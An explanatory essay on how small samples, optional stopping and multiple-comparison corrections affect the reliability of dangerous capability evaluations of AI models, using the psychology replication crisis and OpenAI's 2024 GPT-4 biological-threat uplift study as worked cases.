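# Optional stopping, multiple comparisons and small samples in dangerous capability evaluations

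## What a dangerous capability evaluation measures and how chance enters it

A dangerous capability evaluation tests whether an AI model can do, or help a person do, something that could cause severe harm. The usual subjects are cyberattacks, work towards biological or chemical weapons, and the automation of AI research. *FUSE* (2026), a proposed framework for such tests, defines a dangerous capability as a model's ability to advance an adversary along a path to misuse. The tests measure ability rather than realized harm, which also depends on the user's intent, the setting and any filter on the model's output.

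Most evaluations yield a count or a score, such as the number of tasks that a model solved. Repeating an evaluation on the same model would often give a different result, because language models choose their words partly at random and because human participants vary. These differences nearly cancel out over thousands of attempts, but many dangerous capability evaluations have only ten or twenty. Medicine and psychology have long had problems with errors that come from small samples, from stopping a study once the results look good and from testing many outcomes at once. In dangerous capability evaluations, the same errors can leave a dangerous model without adequate safeguards, because developers use the results to decide how to release it.

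### Who runs the tests and what the results decide

Developers do most of the testing themselves. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, the company ran most of its evaluations in-house. (A system card is a developer's report on its tests of a new model.) Government bodies such as the UK AI Security Institute also test models, as do nonprofits such as METR, which studies AI agents (models that use software tools to carry out tasks with many steps). For its September 2026 evaluation of Claude Opus 5.5, METR (2026) worked under an unpaid agreement, and Anthropic could review and edit the summary before METR signed off on it. METR did not aim to check whether Anthropic had complied with any specific threshold in its policies.

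A capability threshold is a level of ability at which a developer or regulator says a model needs stronger safeguards. Anthropic has two for chemical and biological weapons. A model reaches the lower one, CB-1, if it can significantly help people with basic technical training make and use a known kind of weapon. It reaches CB-2 if it can substitute for the scarce experts a well-resourced team would need to develop a new kind. Anthropic judged, with some uncertainty, that Mythos 5.1 fell short of CB-2. It found it hard to be fully confident about CB-1, so it treated the model as over that threshold as a precaution. It then released the model in two forms: Fable 5.1 for everyone, with safeguards that block high-risk biology and cybersecurity work, and Mythos 5.1 for vetted users, with looser safeguards.

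Deciding whether a model has crossed a threshold takes judgment as well as scores. According to Anthropic's April 2026 system card for an earlier model, Claude Mythos Preview, specialists write up their findings, colleagues comment, and the Responsible Scaling Officer makes the determination. Few thresholds are numerical. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) gave an earlier version of Anthropic's policy 25% for how far it defined its thresholds quantitatively. When Anthropic decided in November 2026 that Claude Mythos 5.2 also fell short of CB-2, Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, agreed with the decision but asked "what kind of higher number would have triggered the threshold". Unless someone specifies beforehand which results would cross the threshold, nobody can calculate how often chance alone would produce them.

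### Three forms of evaluation

The basic unit of data is the trial, which is one independent attempt at an evaluation task by a model or a participant. Trials are easiest to run in automated tasks, where a program gives the model questions or short exercises and scores the answers. On one automated test of virology questions that include images, Mythos 5.1 scored 0.58, compared with an average of 0.221 for human experts.

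Long agent tasks, in which the model receives a goal and a set of tools and works through many steps, cost more to run. In June 2026, METR (2026) ran Claude Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks. Scores on such tasks depend heavily on elicitation, which means using prompts, tools, further training, multiple attempts and computing budget to bring out a model's full ability.

Human uplift studies measure how much better people do at a task with a model than without it. The cleanest design randomly assigns participants to work with or without the model. The result depends on the comparison chosen. For Mythos Preview, Anthropic measured uplift against what people could achieve with the tools of 2023. Developers also run looser exercises with no comparison group, in which experts try the model in their own field and rate its help. Two chemistry experts who rated Mythos 5.1 found it comparable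 to a knowledgeable expert, while a third gave it zero on a scale from zero to four. With so few raters, the choice of whom to invite can change the overall result.

### Rule-in and rule-out claims

A rule-in claim is that a model has a dangerous capability, and a rule-out claim is that the model lacks the capability or has it only below a stated rate. A false rule-in claim is a false alarm, which leads to safeguards that needlessly block legitimate users. If an evaluator misses a capability and wrongly rules it out, the developer may release the model with too little protection.

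Anthropic used to describe its tests as "rule-in" or "rule-out" evaluations, because its policy required a decision on whether each model needed a given level of safeguards. Since revising the policy in February 2026, it has emphasized the two terms less and put more weight on an overall assessment of risk. It must still address whether a model has crossed each threshold, so it still makes both kinds of claim.

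Barnett and Thiergart (2024) argue in *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* that a success establishes a lower bound on what a model can do, while failures establish no upper bound, because better elicitation might have turned them into successes. Their example is OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo, which exploited 5% of one class of flaw in the original tests of a software vulnerability benchmark. With new supporting software from Project Naptime, the same model exploited 71% on a single attempt and all of them when it had several attempts. METR's 38 tasks were also too easy to establish an upper bound on Mythos 5's ability. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) concludes more generally that current tests are not yet sufficient to rule out a given harmful capability.

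Imperfect elicitation and chance both make it hard to rule out a dangerous capability. Even with perfect elicitation, a model whose true success rate is above zero can fail every attempt in an evaluation by chance.

Chance also limits rule-in claims, though less severely. One success shows that a model can do a task, provided the evaluator has checked that the model did the task and did not find a leaked answer or a fault in the scoring. But one success is weak evidence of how often the model would succeed. One success in 20 attempts is compatible with a long-run success rate of one in 800 or one in four. How much the rate matters depends on the threat. An attacker who can retry easily, and can tell when an attempt has worked, may need only a rare success, but one who needs ten steps in a row to work, each with a 50% chance, will succeed about once in a thousand tries.

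### A model tried twenty times

Suppose a developer has promised stronger safeguards for any model that completes a certain simulated attack in more than 5% of attempts. An evaluator runs 20 attempts, and the model succeeds in three.

The success rate is the long-run share of trials that would succeed under a stated setup. Evaluators can't observe this rate directly, so the 15% in the evaluator's record is an estimate, and its difference from the true rate is sampling error. A confidence interval shows how large this error might be. A 95% interval comes from a method that would capture the true rate in at least 95% of repeated studies. For three successes in 20 trials, the standard exact method gives an interval from 3% to 38%.

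Many reports use a shortcut, the observed rate plus or minus 1.96 standard errors, where the standard error is √(p(1 − p)/n) for an observed rate p and n trials. Here the standard error is √(0.15 × 0.85/20), or about 0.08, so the interval runs from −1% to 31%, even though a success rate can't be negative. The shortcut relies on the central limit theorem (CLT), by which averages of many independent results follow a bell curve, and 20 results are too few for this when the rate is near zero. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, showed that such methods usually make error bars much too small on small benchmarks. They advise evaluators with fewer than a few hundred datapoints to use other methods.

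The p-value is the probability of three or more successes in 20 attempts if the true rate is exactly 5%. The probabilities of zero, one and two successes are 0.3585, 0.3774 and 0.1887, which add up to 0.9246, so the p-value is about 0.075. This calculation assumes the 5% rate, so it doesn't give the probability that the rate is 5%, though people often misread it that way.

The significance level is the p-value at or below which the evaluator has decided, in advance, to declare a positive result. It is conventionally 0.05, which limits the chance of a false alarm to at most 5%. Three successes are not significant at that level, but four would be, with a p-value of 0.016. Finding "no significant evidence" does not show that the model is below the developer's 5% limit, because the interval extends up to 38%. The record therefore supports neither a rule-in claim nor a rule-out claim.

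Power is the probability that a study detects an effect of a stated size if the effect is real. In the example, detection means at least four successes:

| True success rate | Chance of four or more successes in 20 attempts |
|---|---|
| 5% | 1.6% |
| 10% | 13% |
| 15% | 35% |
| 20% | 59% |
| 30% | 89% |

The top row shows the chance of a false alarm for a model exactly at the limit, and the other rows show the power. About 65% of such evaluations would miss a model that succeeds three times as often as the developer allows. With 60 attempts and a threshold of seven successes, the power against a true rate of 15% rises to about 82%. All these figures assume independent attempts at one task, and they don't show how the model would do at a different one.

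### Four practices, and the reasons for small samples

Published evaluations differ from this simple example in four main ways. Some have few trials, so their intervals are wide, their power is low, and they can easily miss a real capability. Some have no fixed number of attempts, and if the evaluator uses the results so far to decide when to stop (optional stopping) without allowing for this in the analysis, false alarms become more frequent than the significance level implies. In best-of-n reporting, the evaluator publishes the highest of several scores, or counts a task as solved if any of several attempts succeeds, so the figure tends to rise with the number of attempts even though the model has not changed. The formal version is pass@k, the probability of at least one success in k attempts. In unplanned analyses, the evaluator runs several tests (multiple comparisons) or picks the test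 after seeing the data (post hoc analysis), and both make a positive result by chance more likely. The usual protection against unplanned analyses is preregistration, in which researchers publicly record their hypotheses, sample size and analysis before seeing any data.

More trials would remedy small samples, but they take effort and time. Anthropic counts uplift trials among its "high-effort" methods and may omit them for models that do not advance the frontier. METR had access to Opus 5.5 for ten business days and used five tasks. METR (2026) also had ten business days with Mythos 5.1 and relied mainly on information from Anthropic, including scores on 212 benchmarks. Studies with people take even longer. Anthropic ran its uplift trials for Mythos Preview on an earlier snapshot of the model because it could not wait for the final one.

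Suitable participants are also scarce. In one exercise with Mythos 5.1, five PhD biologists each worked with a language model specialist for 16 hours on a defensive problem in plant disease. Only two of the teams included experts in that field, so the comparison between specialists and generalists was between two teams and three. The corresponding exercise for Mythos 5.2 was larger, with 16 participants in each of two scenarios, according to the passages of its system card that Mowshowitz quotes.

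Secrecy narrows the pool further, because a realistic test of weapons-related skill can create information hazards, meaning knowledge that could help someone cause harm if it spread. Organizers have reason to restrict who takes part and what they publish, which makes it harder for other groups to repeat a study and add to the data. The *Singapore Consensus* notes that methods for drawing out more dangerous capabilities could also be sensitive to share.

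### Sampling error and the realism of the task

More trials would shrink the sampling error, but they would not show whether the task represents the real threat. If the invented model had succeeded 300 times in 2,000 attempts, the interval would narrow to roughly 13% to 17%, but that would still be a success rate on a simulation. Barnett and Thiergart give the example of a model that correctly answers 60% of the cybersecurity questions in a standard set. One can predict a similar score on other questions from that set, but real attacks do not come from it. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) likewise says that the importance of a test depends on whether the tested abilities transfer to the environments, tools and permissions of the real case.

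Anthropic has run into this problem with an automated test of whether a model can design DNA fragments that get past gene synthesis companies' screening systems. It plans to retire the test because it increasingly doubts that a good score means the designs would work biologically. Removing that doubt would require laboratory evidence rather than more trials. The subject here is sampling error, which can often be calculated from the counts an evaluator publishes.

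## What psychology learned from its replication crisis

The sampling error calculated from an evaluator's counts is correct only if the evaluator fixed the number of trials and the analysis in advance and reported every result. In the early 2010s, psychologists realized that their studies often did not meet these conditions. Many findings did not hold up when other researchers repeated the experiments, and the episode became known as the replication crisis.

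An early cause of alarm was a 2011 paper in which the psychologist Daryl Bem reported evidence of extrasensory perception in college students. In his first experiment, 100 students guessed where on a screen an erotic picture would appear. They were right 53.1% of the time, compared with the 50% expected by chance, with a p-value of 0.01. Gelman and Loken (2013), in *The garden of forking paths*, recount that a top journal published the paper and that independent attempts to replicate it failed. Bem had used methods generally accepted in his field, so psychologists had reason to doubt other findings based on those methods.

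### Four choices that produce false positives

Simmons, Nelson and Simonsohn (2011), in *False-Positive Psychology*, measured how much harm those methods could do. They simulated experiments with two groups of 20 people whose scores came from the same bell curve, so any significant difference between the groups was a false positive (in a capability evaluation, a false alarm). A researcher who planned a single test would get a false positive 5% of the time. They then gave the simulated researcher choices that real researchers often have, and counted how often at least one of the resulting analyses was significant. They ran each scenario 15,000 times.

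In the scenario with extra outcomes, the researcher measures two related things, such as how much people like a product and how much they would pay for it, then tests each one and their average. In the scenario with extra participants, the researcher tests after 20 people per group and, if the result is not significant, adds 10 more per group and tests again.

In another scenario, the researcher compares the groups without adjustment, then adjusts for gender as a covariate (a background variable that an analysis can adjust for), then checks whether the effect differs between men and women. In the last scenario, the researcher runs three conditions (low, medium and high) and can compare any two of them or look for a trend across all three.

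| Choices left open | p below 0.05 | p below 0.01 |
|---|---|---|
| Two outcomes | 9.5% | 2.2% |
| Extra participants | 7.7% | 1.6% |
| Gender as a covariate | 11.7% | 2.7% |
| Dropping a condition | 12.6% | 2.8% |
| Outcomes and participants | 14.4% | 3.3% |
| Outcomes, participants and gender | 30.9% | 8.4% |
| All four | 60.7% | 21.5% |

Each choice looks minor alone, but together they raise the false-positive rate twelvefold, because the researcher can combine every outcome with every covariate and every pair of conditions. Even at a stricter significance level of 0.01, the false-positive rate would still be one in five.

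"False-Positive Psychology" also included a real experiment to show how a false positive looks in print. A short report of it said that 20 students were nearly a year and a half younger after hearing the Beatles' "When I'm Sixty-Four" than after hearing an instrumental piece, with a p-value of 0.040. Every statement in that report was true, but it left out that the researchers had tested 34 students with three songs, asked a dozen questions, and checked the results after about every ten participants. The effect also depended on adjusting for the age of each student's father, without which the p-value was 0.33.

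The 61% figure shows how often these practices can produce false positives in simulations, and does not estimate how much of the literature is false. *Estimating the False Discovery Risk of Psychology Science* (2022) points out that many later articles nevertheless cited the simulations as evidence that the real rate of false positives is high.

The simulated researcher also wants a positive result, so every choice pushes towards a false positive. A developer who hopes to release a model may want a negative result. If that developer tested several outcomes and emphasized those that showed no uplift, the same freedom would lead to missed capabilities, which some evaluators consider the more serious error.

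### Why repeated looks raise the error rate

In one survey that Simmons and colleagues cite, about 70% of behavioral scientists admitted to using interim results to decide when to stop collecting data. Adding participants after a disappointing test seems harmless because more data usually makes a study better.

A p-value moves up and down as data come in, even when there is no effect, so each check is another chance for it to fall below 0.05 by luck. A researcher who stops when it does never collects the later data that might have pushed it back up.

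In 1969, Armitage, McPherson and Rowe calculated the false positive rate for a researcher who tests at the 5% level at every look at the data and stops at the first significant result. The table gives their rates for 1, 10, 20, 50 and 100 looks, as reproduced by Ludbrook (2003), *Interim analyses of data as they accumulate in laboratory experimentation*. The other rates are from Pocock (1978), *Size of cancer clinical trials and stopping rules*.

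| Number of looks | Chance of at least one false positive |
|---|---|
| 1 | 5% |
| 2 | 8% |
| 5 | 14% |
| 10 | 19% |
| 20 | 25% |
| 50 | 32% |
| 100 | 37% |
| 1,000 | 53% |

Ten looks at one growing dataset give a false positive 19% of the time, compared with 40% for ten unrelated tests, because successive looks share most of their data. But the rate keeps rising with more looks, and a researcher who could go on forever would be certain to find a significant result. Patra and Jha (2026), in *Claims, Designs, and Guarantees*, simulated 100 looks and got 37.6%, almost exactly the 1969 figure.

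These rates apply to scores that follow a bell curve. The rates for pass-or-fail results are lower, at 5.5% after ten observations and 23% after 100 in Ludbrook's table, because a few passes and failures often cannot reach significance.

The effect can still be large in a capability evaluation. In the earlier example of 20 attempts and a developer's 5% limit, a single test at the end gives a false alarm 1.6% of the time for a model exactly at the limit. Suppose the evaluator instead tests after every attempt and stops at the first p-value of 0.05 or less. A success on the first attempt is then enough for an alarm, as are two successes in the first seven attempts, three in the first 16 or four in 20. The chance of a false alarm rises to about 10%.

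Researchers often have good reasons to look at results early. Doctors do not want to keep giving patients an inferior treatment, and an evaluator may not want to pay for attempts that will not change the conclusion. Pocock surveyed the organizers of 40 cancer trials and found that 33 had analyzed results while the trial was running. Of the 38 who answered a question about stopping rules, 22 had none. For a trial with ten planned looks, he proposed stopping only if the p-value fell below about 0.01. Statisticians have since developed other tests for repeated looks, while many Bayesians hold that the stopping rule does not affect the strength of the evidence.

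Optional stopping raises the false-positive rate, but it also raises power, because a researcher who continues after a negative result has more chances to detect a real effect. *Questionable research practices may have little effect on replicability* argues that the net effect on how many findings replicate therefore needs to be calculated. Even with the added power, the reported p-value still understates how easily chance could have produced the result.

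### Forking paths

Simmons and colleagues rejected the idea of correcting for this by demanding a lower p-value from researchers who had more choices, because nobody can say how many choices contributed to a given finding. Gelman and Loken argued that even a researcher who runs only one test can have the same problem.

Suppose a researcher measures two unrelated outcomes, sees which one differs more between the groups, and tests only that one. Although the researcher runs a single test, the false-positive rate is 9.75%, the same as if they had tested both and reported the better result. The p-value has to account for the possibility that, with different data, the researcher would have tested the other outcome. Gelman and Loken call this the garden of forking paths. The researcher follows one path, and each step seems the only sensible one given the data.

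Their examples include a 2013 study by Beall and Tracy, who reported that women at peak fertility were three times more likely to wear red or pink. Beall and Tracy combined the two colors, but a difference in either color alone would also have fitted their theory. They counted days 6 to 14 of the menstrual cycle as peak fertility and compared them with all other days. Another team, publishing in the same journal that year, compared days 7 to 14 with days 17 to 25. Neither team preregistered its choices.

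Beall and Tracy replied that they had set out to test one specific hypothesis drawn from earlier work. Gelman and Loken accepted this but answered that one scientific hypothesis can correspond to many statistical tests. They concluded that the evidence was weaker than the p-values implied and that readers should treat such studies as exploratory, but not that the claimed effects were false.

Capability evaluations involve similar choices. An evaluator may have to decide whether to count an attempt as a failure if a software fault cut it short, or whether to count a nearly complete attack as a success. Either decision may be reasonable, but an evaluator who already knows the score can unknowingly choose the one that leads to the expected conclusion.

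### Prior odds and low power

Even a study with a fixed sample and a single planned test can mislead if the hypothesis was unlikely to begin with. Ioannidis (2005), in *Why Most Published Research Findings Are False*, made this argument with a short formula. Let R be the ratio of true to false hypotheses among those that a field tests, and let α be the significance level. The share of significant findings that are true is then

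power × R / (power × R + α)

If researchers test 1,000 hypotheses, of which 100 are true, with 80% power they detect 80 of the true ones. At the 5% significance level, they also get 45 false positives from the other 900, so 64% of their significant findings are true. But *Power failure* (Button et al., 2013) estimated the median power of neuroscience studies at about 21%. With that much power, the researchers detect only 21 true effects and still get 45 false positives, so 32% of their significant findings are true.

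A significant result can be far less likely to be real when a study tests many hypotheses. Ioannidis considers a study of 100,000 genetic variants, about ten of which affect the risk of schizophrenia. With 60% power, the study would find six of the ten and about 5,000 false positives, so a variant that barely reaches significance has roughly a 0.12% chance of being real.

He also adds a term for bias, the share of results that would have been negative but that researchers report as positive. If this share is 10% in the example with 1,000 hypotheses and 21% power, the proportion of positive findings that are true falls from 32% to about 18%.

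Goodman and Greenland (2007), in *Why Most Published Research Findings Are False: Problems in the Analysis*, agreed with Ioannidis that there are more false claims than many people suspect, but found his proof partly circular. They argued that his model gives any study so little weight that even strong evidence cannot overcome low prior odds. Ioannidis (2007) answered that his examples ranged from 0.1% to 85% credibility, depending on the type of study. The dispute is mainly about which numbers to put into the formula, and whether "most" findings are false depends on those numbers.

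The prior odds of a real effect are often higher in a capability evaluation than in a search through the genome. If a model's predecessor nearly completed a task, for example, the new model's success would be unsurprising. High prior odds make a positive result more credible and a negative one less so. Suppose half of the models that reach the 20-attempt test have a true success rate of 15%, and the other half are exactly at the 5% limit. The test would give a negative result for 65% of the more capable models and 98% of the others. About 40% of negative results would then come from models that succeed three times as often as the developer allows.

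Some researchers have wrongly concluded that larger samples make false positives more likely. Simmons, Nelson and Simonsohn (2018) quote a 2012 article that cited *False-Positive Psychology* to defend its small sample, arguing that an unnecessarily large one might have produced a false positive. With a fixed plan, the false-positive rate is 5% at any sample size, and a smaller sample only makes true effects harder to detect.

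### Why significant results from small studies exaggerate

Low power also exaggerates the effects that researchers do find. In the 20-attempt test, a significant result requires at least four successes, an observed rate of 20%. If the model's true rate is 10%, the observed rate in every significant result is therefore at least double the true rate, and the average is 22%. This happens even when every calculation is correct, because the evaluator pays attention only to the significant results.

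*Beyond Power Calculations* (Gelman and Carlin, 2014) proposed that researchers planning or interpreting a study estimate how much a significant result is likely to exaggerate the true effect, and how likely it is to point in the wrong direction. If an uplift study has 20 people in each group and access to a model raises scores by 0.2 standard deviations, conventionally a small effect, its power is only about 10%. The observed difference must be at least about 0.6 standard deviations to reach significance, and the average significant result is nearly four times the true effect. About one significant result in 20 would suggest that the model lowered scores.

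The same pattern appears in medicine, where trials are usually larger. In an analysis of 23,551 randomized trials described by Patra and Jha, van Zwet and colleagues (2024) estimated that results with the p-values most often reported as significant exaggerate the effect on average. The 95% intervals around these results contain the true effect only about 90% of the time.

For rule-in claims, this means the first striking success rate from a small evaluation is probably too high, even if the capability is real. A larger follow-up will tend to give a lower rate, and the drop alone is not evidence that the model has become less capable.

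### What happened when researchers repeated the studies

The Open Science Collaboration (2015), in *Estimating the reproducibility of psychological science*, repeated 100 published studies. The original studies had reported significant results 97% of the time, but only 36% of the replications did. The replication effects were on average about half the size of the originals, as one would expect if the original researchers had published mainly significant results.

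*Investigating the replicability of the social and behavioural sciences* (Tyner et al., 2026), a later and larger project covering more of the social sciences, tested 274 claims from 164 papers published between 2009 and 2018. The replications found significant results in the original direction for 55.1% of the claims and 49.3% of the papers. The typical replication had a 99.6% chance of detecting an effect as large as the original one, so bad luck explains few of the failures if the original estimates were right. If those estimates were exaggerated, some of the effects may be real but too small for these replications to detect reliably.

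*Is a 55% Replication Rate Too Low, Too High, or Just Right?* argues that nobody can call that rate too low without first saying what rate would be acceptable. A field that tests bold ideas should expect more failed replications than one that tests safe ones. An evaluator who reports a model's capability to a regulator can tolerate fewer such failures, because a developer may decide on safeguards before anyone repeats the test.

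### The case for and against preregistration

The main reform to come out of the crisis was preregistration. Its stricter form is the Registered Report, in which a journal accepts a study based on its plan, before anyone knows the results. This removes the incentive to find significant results and stops the journal from rejecting negative ones. Patra and Jha report that Scheel and colleagues (2021) found support for the first hypothesis in 96% of ordinary psychology articles and 44% of Registered Reports.

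A gap that wide suggests that selection and flexible analysis had inflated the share of positive results in the ordinary literature, but it does not show how much each contributed. Researchers also chose which format to use, and may have used Registered Reports for riskier hypotheses, which would lower the share of positive results in those reports even if everyone analyzed their data the same way.

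Szollosi and colleagues (2020), in *Is Preregistration Worthwhile?*, doubt that preregistration improves science much. They argue that a statistical test is informative only if the statistical model matches the theory being tested, and that announcing the test in advance does not improve a poor match. They also see little reason to expect that writing a plan will lead researchers to better theories. The objection also applies to capability evaluations, since an evaluator could preregister every detail of a test whose tasks barely resemble the real threat. Preregistration would still make that test's error rate easier to interpret, but this is a narrower benefit than its supporters sometimes claim.

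Preregistration also fails if researchers do not follow the plan and nobody checks. In 2023, Protzko and colleagues published *High replicability of newly discovered social-behavioural findings is achievable* in *Nature Human Behaviour*. Bak-Coleman and Devezer wrote a critique, and the journal retracted the paper in September 2024 after an investigation of more than seven months (Jessica, 2024, *Well, today we find our heroes flying along smoothly…*). The retraction notice, quoted in *An own-goal in replication science* (2024), cites a "lack of preregistration for measures and analyses supporting the titular claim" and says that the authors selected outcome measures and analyses with knowledge of the data. The article had stated that the authors preregistered this work, and only readers who compared the article with the registered plan could have found the discrepancy.

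## OpenAI's 2024 study of GPT-4 and biological threats: correcting for many comparisons

The standard correction for running many statistical tests is to require stronger evidence from each one. In a safety evaluation this can do harm, because a stricter test is more likely to miss a real effect. An early dispute over the correction concerned OpenAI's 2024 study of whether GPT-4, then its most capable model, could help people plan a biological attack.

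For *Building an early warning system for LLM-aided biological threat creation* (2024), OpenAI recruited 50 biology experts with PhDs and laboratory experience, and 50 students who had taken at least one university biology course. It randomly assigned half of each group to use only the internet and half to use the internet and GPT-4, which made four arms of 25 people. The experts' version of GPT-4 did not refuse dangerous questions, while the students had the ordinary version.

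Participants worked alone for up to five hours on five research tasks, one for each stage of creating a threat (ideation, acquisition, magnification, formulation and release). Graders who did not know which participants had used the model scored each answer from 1 to 10 for accuracy, completeness and innovation. OpenAI also recorded how long each task took and how difficult the participants found it.

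With GPT-4, average accuracy was 0.88 points higher among experts and 0.25 points higher among students. Completeness rose by 0.82 points among experts and 0.41 points among students. The other three metrics did not clearly change.

OpenAI compared the arms with one-sided t-tests. A t-test compares the difference between two averages with the difference that chance would typically produce, and a one-sided test counts only an improvement as a positive result. After a Bonferroni correction for multiple comparisons, none of the differences was significant. A second test, based only on the rank order of the scores, gave the same result. OpenAI concluded that GPT-4 provides "at most a mild uplift" in accuracy, too small to be conclusive.

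OpenAI reported that the difference was not significant, but said in a footnote that it would have been if the study had assessed only total accuracy and so had not adjusted for multiple comparisons. The footnote gives no p-value and does not specify whether it refers to the experts, the students or both.

### Bonferroni, Holm and the false discovery rate

If GPT-4 had no effect on any of 50 independent outcomes, the chance of at least one p-value below 0.05 would be 1 − 0.95⁵⁰, or about 92%. The Bonferroni correction keeps the chance of any false positive at or below the significance level α by requiring each p-value to be α/m or less, where m is the number of tests. It works because the chance that at least one of several events happens is never more than the sum of their separate chances, which here is at most m × α/m = α. This limit holds however the outcomes are related, but the correction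 is stricter than it needs to be when they rise and fall together, as accuracy and completeness probably do.

Holm (1979), in *A Simple Sequentially Rejective Multiple Test Procedure*, improved on Bonferroni's method. His method sorts the p-values and compares the smallest with α/m. If that one passes, it compares the next smallest with the looser threshold α/(m − 1), then the next with α/(m − 2), and so on until one fails. The chance of any false positive is still at most α, and the method never finds fewer effects than Bonferroni's. Holm gave an example with ten tests, of which four had very large real effects, two had moderate ones and four had none. Bonferroni's method detected both moderate effects 44% of the time, and Holm's 57%. Holm's method would not have made any of OpenAI's results significant, because its first step is the Bonferroni test, which none of them passed.

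*Controlling the False Discovery Rate* (Benjamini and Hochberg, 1995) proposed limiting the false discovery rate, which is the expected share of false positives among the positive results. This is more lenient than limiting the chance of getting any false positive at all. To keep the rate at or below 5% across m tests, a researcher sorts the p-values and compares the smallest with 0.05/m, the second smallest with twice that, the third with three times that, and so on. The researcher then finds the largest p-value that is at or below its threshold and counts that result as positive, along with every result that has a smaller p-value.

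Benjamini and Hochberg applied their method to 15 outcomes from a trial of heart attack treatments. The difference in deaths had the fourth-smallest p-value, 0.0095. Bonferroni's limit for 15 tests is 0.0033 and Holm's limit at the fourth step is 0.0042, so the reduction in deaths with the new treatment is not statistically significant under either method. It is significant under the Benjamini–Hochberg method, which has a limit of 0.0133 for the fourth-smallest p-value.

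Benjamini and Hochberg thought their method suited studies in which several outcomes contribute to one overall judgment of a treatment, because a few false positives among many real effects would not overturn that judgment. Uplift studies have this form, and so do release decisions based on many automated tests. With 50 tests, ten results with p-values of 0.01 would all count as significant under their method, but none would under Bonferroni's. However, their proof assumed that the tests were independent, and each of OpenAI's participants contributed to 25 outcomes.

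### How 50 tests would affect a study of this size

OpenAI did not state how many tests it corrected for. It wrote that it ran the t-tests "across all metrics, for each task, and for each cohort", which implies five metrics, five tasks and two cohorts, or 50 tests. Each test would then need a p-value of 0.001 or less to be significant.

Suppose GPT-4 really raised scores on a task by half a standard deviation, conventionally a medium effect. With 25 people in each arm, the standard error of the difference is √(2/25), or 0.28 standard deviations, so the true effect is 1.77 standard errors. A one-sided test at the 0.05 level requires an observed difference of 1.64 standard errors, which the study would reach about 55% of the time. At the 0.001 level, the test requires 3.09 standard errors, and the power falls to about 9%. The table repeats this calculation for other numbers of tests, using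 a normal approximation.

| Tests counted | Level for each test | Power with 25 people per arm | People per arm for 80% power |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.05 | 55% | 50 |
| 2 (total accuracy in each cohort) | 0.025 | 42% | 63 |
| 10 (accuracy on each task in each cohort) | 0.005 | 21% | 94 |
| 50 (every metric) | 0.001 | 9% | 124 |

Under this correction, asking participants how hard they found each task made it harder to detect a gain in accuracy, even though their answers have little to do with the danger. *What's wrong with Bonferroni adjustments*, a critique from medicine, notes that most supporters of the method would count at least every test in a report. It also warns that the method does not guarantee a "prudent" reading of results, because a doctor who applied it to a blood test for heart attacks could send a sick patient home.

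OpenAI acknowledged that its study could detect only very large effects. It had kept the sample small partly to limit how many people learned about dangerous topics. The scoring may have reduced the study's statistical power further. Walsh (2024) noted in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* that a participant who missed an early step got no credit for later steps, even correct ones. Two people with nearly the same knowledge could therefore get very different scores, which makes a real difference between groups harder to detect.

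Small samples remain a problem in this field. *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025) acknowledges that its study was also too small to yield significant results, and recommends that future studies focus on how AI helps people.

### Marcus's criticism

Gary Marcus, a professor emeritus at New York University, argued in his newsletter that OpenAI had misanalyzed its data, probably by accident, and so understated the risk. His best argument was that the study needed only one test because it had one obvious hypothesis from the start, that access to the model makes people more accurate. He wrote that the Bonferroni correction is meant for "fishing expeditions", in which a researcher with no clear hypothesis tries many tests and reports whichever one works.

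Rubin (2024), in *Inconsistent multiple testing corrections*, gives a more general reason to agree. He argues that a researcher who corrects for a family of tests should draw a conclusion about the whole family, for example that GPT-4 improved at least one of the 50 outcomes. Drawing conclusions only about individual outcomes, such as accuracy on one task, would be inconsistent with the correction.

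Even without a correction, testing total accuracy has the advantage that averaging five tasks cancels out some of the luck in each. Suppose the model raises scores on every task by half a standard deviation, and people's scores on any two tasks have a correlation of 0.3. The effect on the average is then 0.75 standard deviations, and the power of a single test at the 0.05 level rises from 55% to 85%. The total can therefore be significant even when none of the five tasks is significant individually.

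However, OpenAI presented accuracy as one of five metrics and did not name it as the primary outcome. If completeness had shown the larger gain, critics could have argued that completeness was the obvious metric to test. One compromise would be to count four tests, for accuracy and completeness in each cohort, and require a p-value below 0.0125. In the example with averaged scores, the power would then be about 66%, far higher than with 50 separate tests.

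If the footnote refers to the experts' gain of 0.88 points, it also limits how large the true gain could be. A gain is significant in a one-sided test on 50 people only if it is at least 1.68 standard errors, so the standard error would be at most 0.52 points. The upper end of the 95% confidence interval would then be at most about 1.9 points. "At most a mild uplift" is a fair description if 1.9 points out of 10 is mild, but OpenAI wrote that it did not know how large an increase would be dangerous. An equivalence test, which checks whether an effect is smaller than a stated limit, would have required OpenAI to choose that limit.

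Marcus also relied on OpenAI's count of how many people scored at least 8 out of 10 for accuracy. On each of the five tasks, more experts reached that score with GPT-4 than without it. Marcus compared this to getting tails on five coin flips in a row, which has a 1 in 32 chance, and called the result significant "even by that crude measure".

The comparison fails because the same 50 experts did all five tasks. If chance put the stronger biologists in the GPT-4 arm, that arm would tend to score higher on every task. If scores follow a bell curve and the correlation between any two tasks is 0.5, the GPT-4 arm would score higher on all five tasks one time in six even if the model had no effect. With a correlation of 0.3, this would happen about one time in ten.

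A colleague of Marcus's made a similar argument from the average scores, which favored GPT-4 in nine of ten comparisons across the two cohorts. If GPT-4 had no effect and the comparisons were independent, a result at least this favorable would occur about 1% of the time. If the comparisons within each cohort had a correlation of 0.5, it would occur about 8% of the time. The pattern still suggests that GPT-4 helped, but the evidence is much weaker than it would be if the comparisons were independent.

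His most striking figure was that experts were four times as likely to succeed at the formulation task with GPT-4. Four of the 25 experts with the model scored at least 8, compared with one of the 25 without it. If those five experts had been assigned to the two arms at random, at least four of them would land in the GPT-4 arm about 17% of the time (one-sided Fisher's exact test, p ≈ 0.17). If one more expert without the model had reached 8, the ratio would have been two instead of four.

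Marcus also picked this task after seeing the results for all five. If the model had no effect and the tasks were independent, at least one of the five would give a p-value this low up to 60% of the time. He criticized OpenAI for correcting too much, but he should have corrected for choosing one task out of five in this part of his argument, and he did not.

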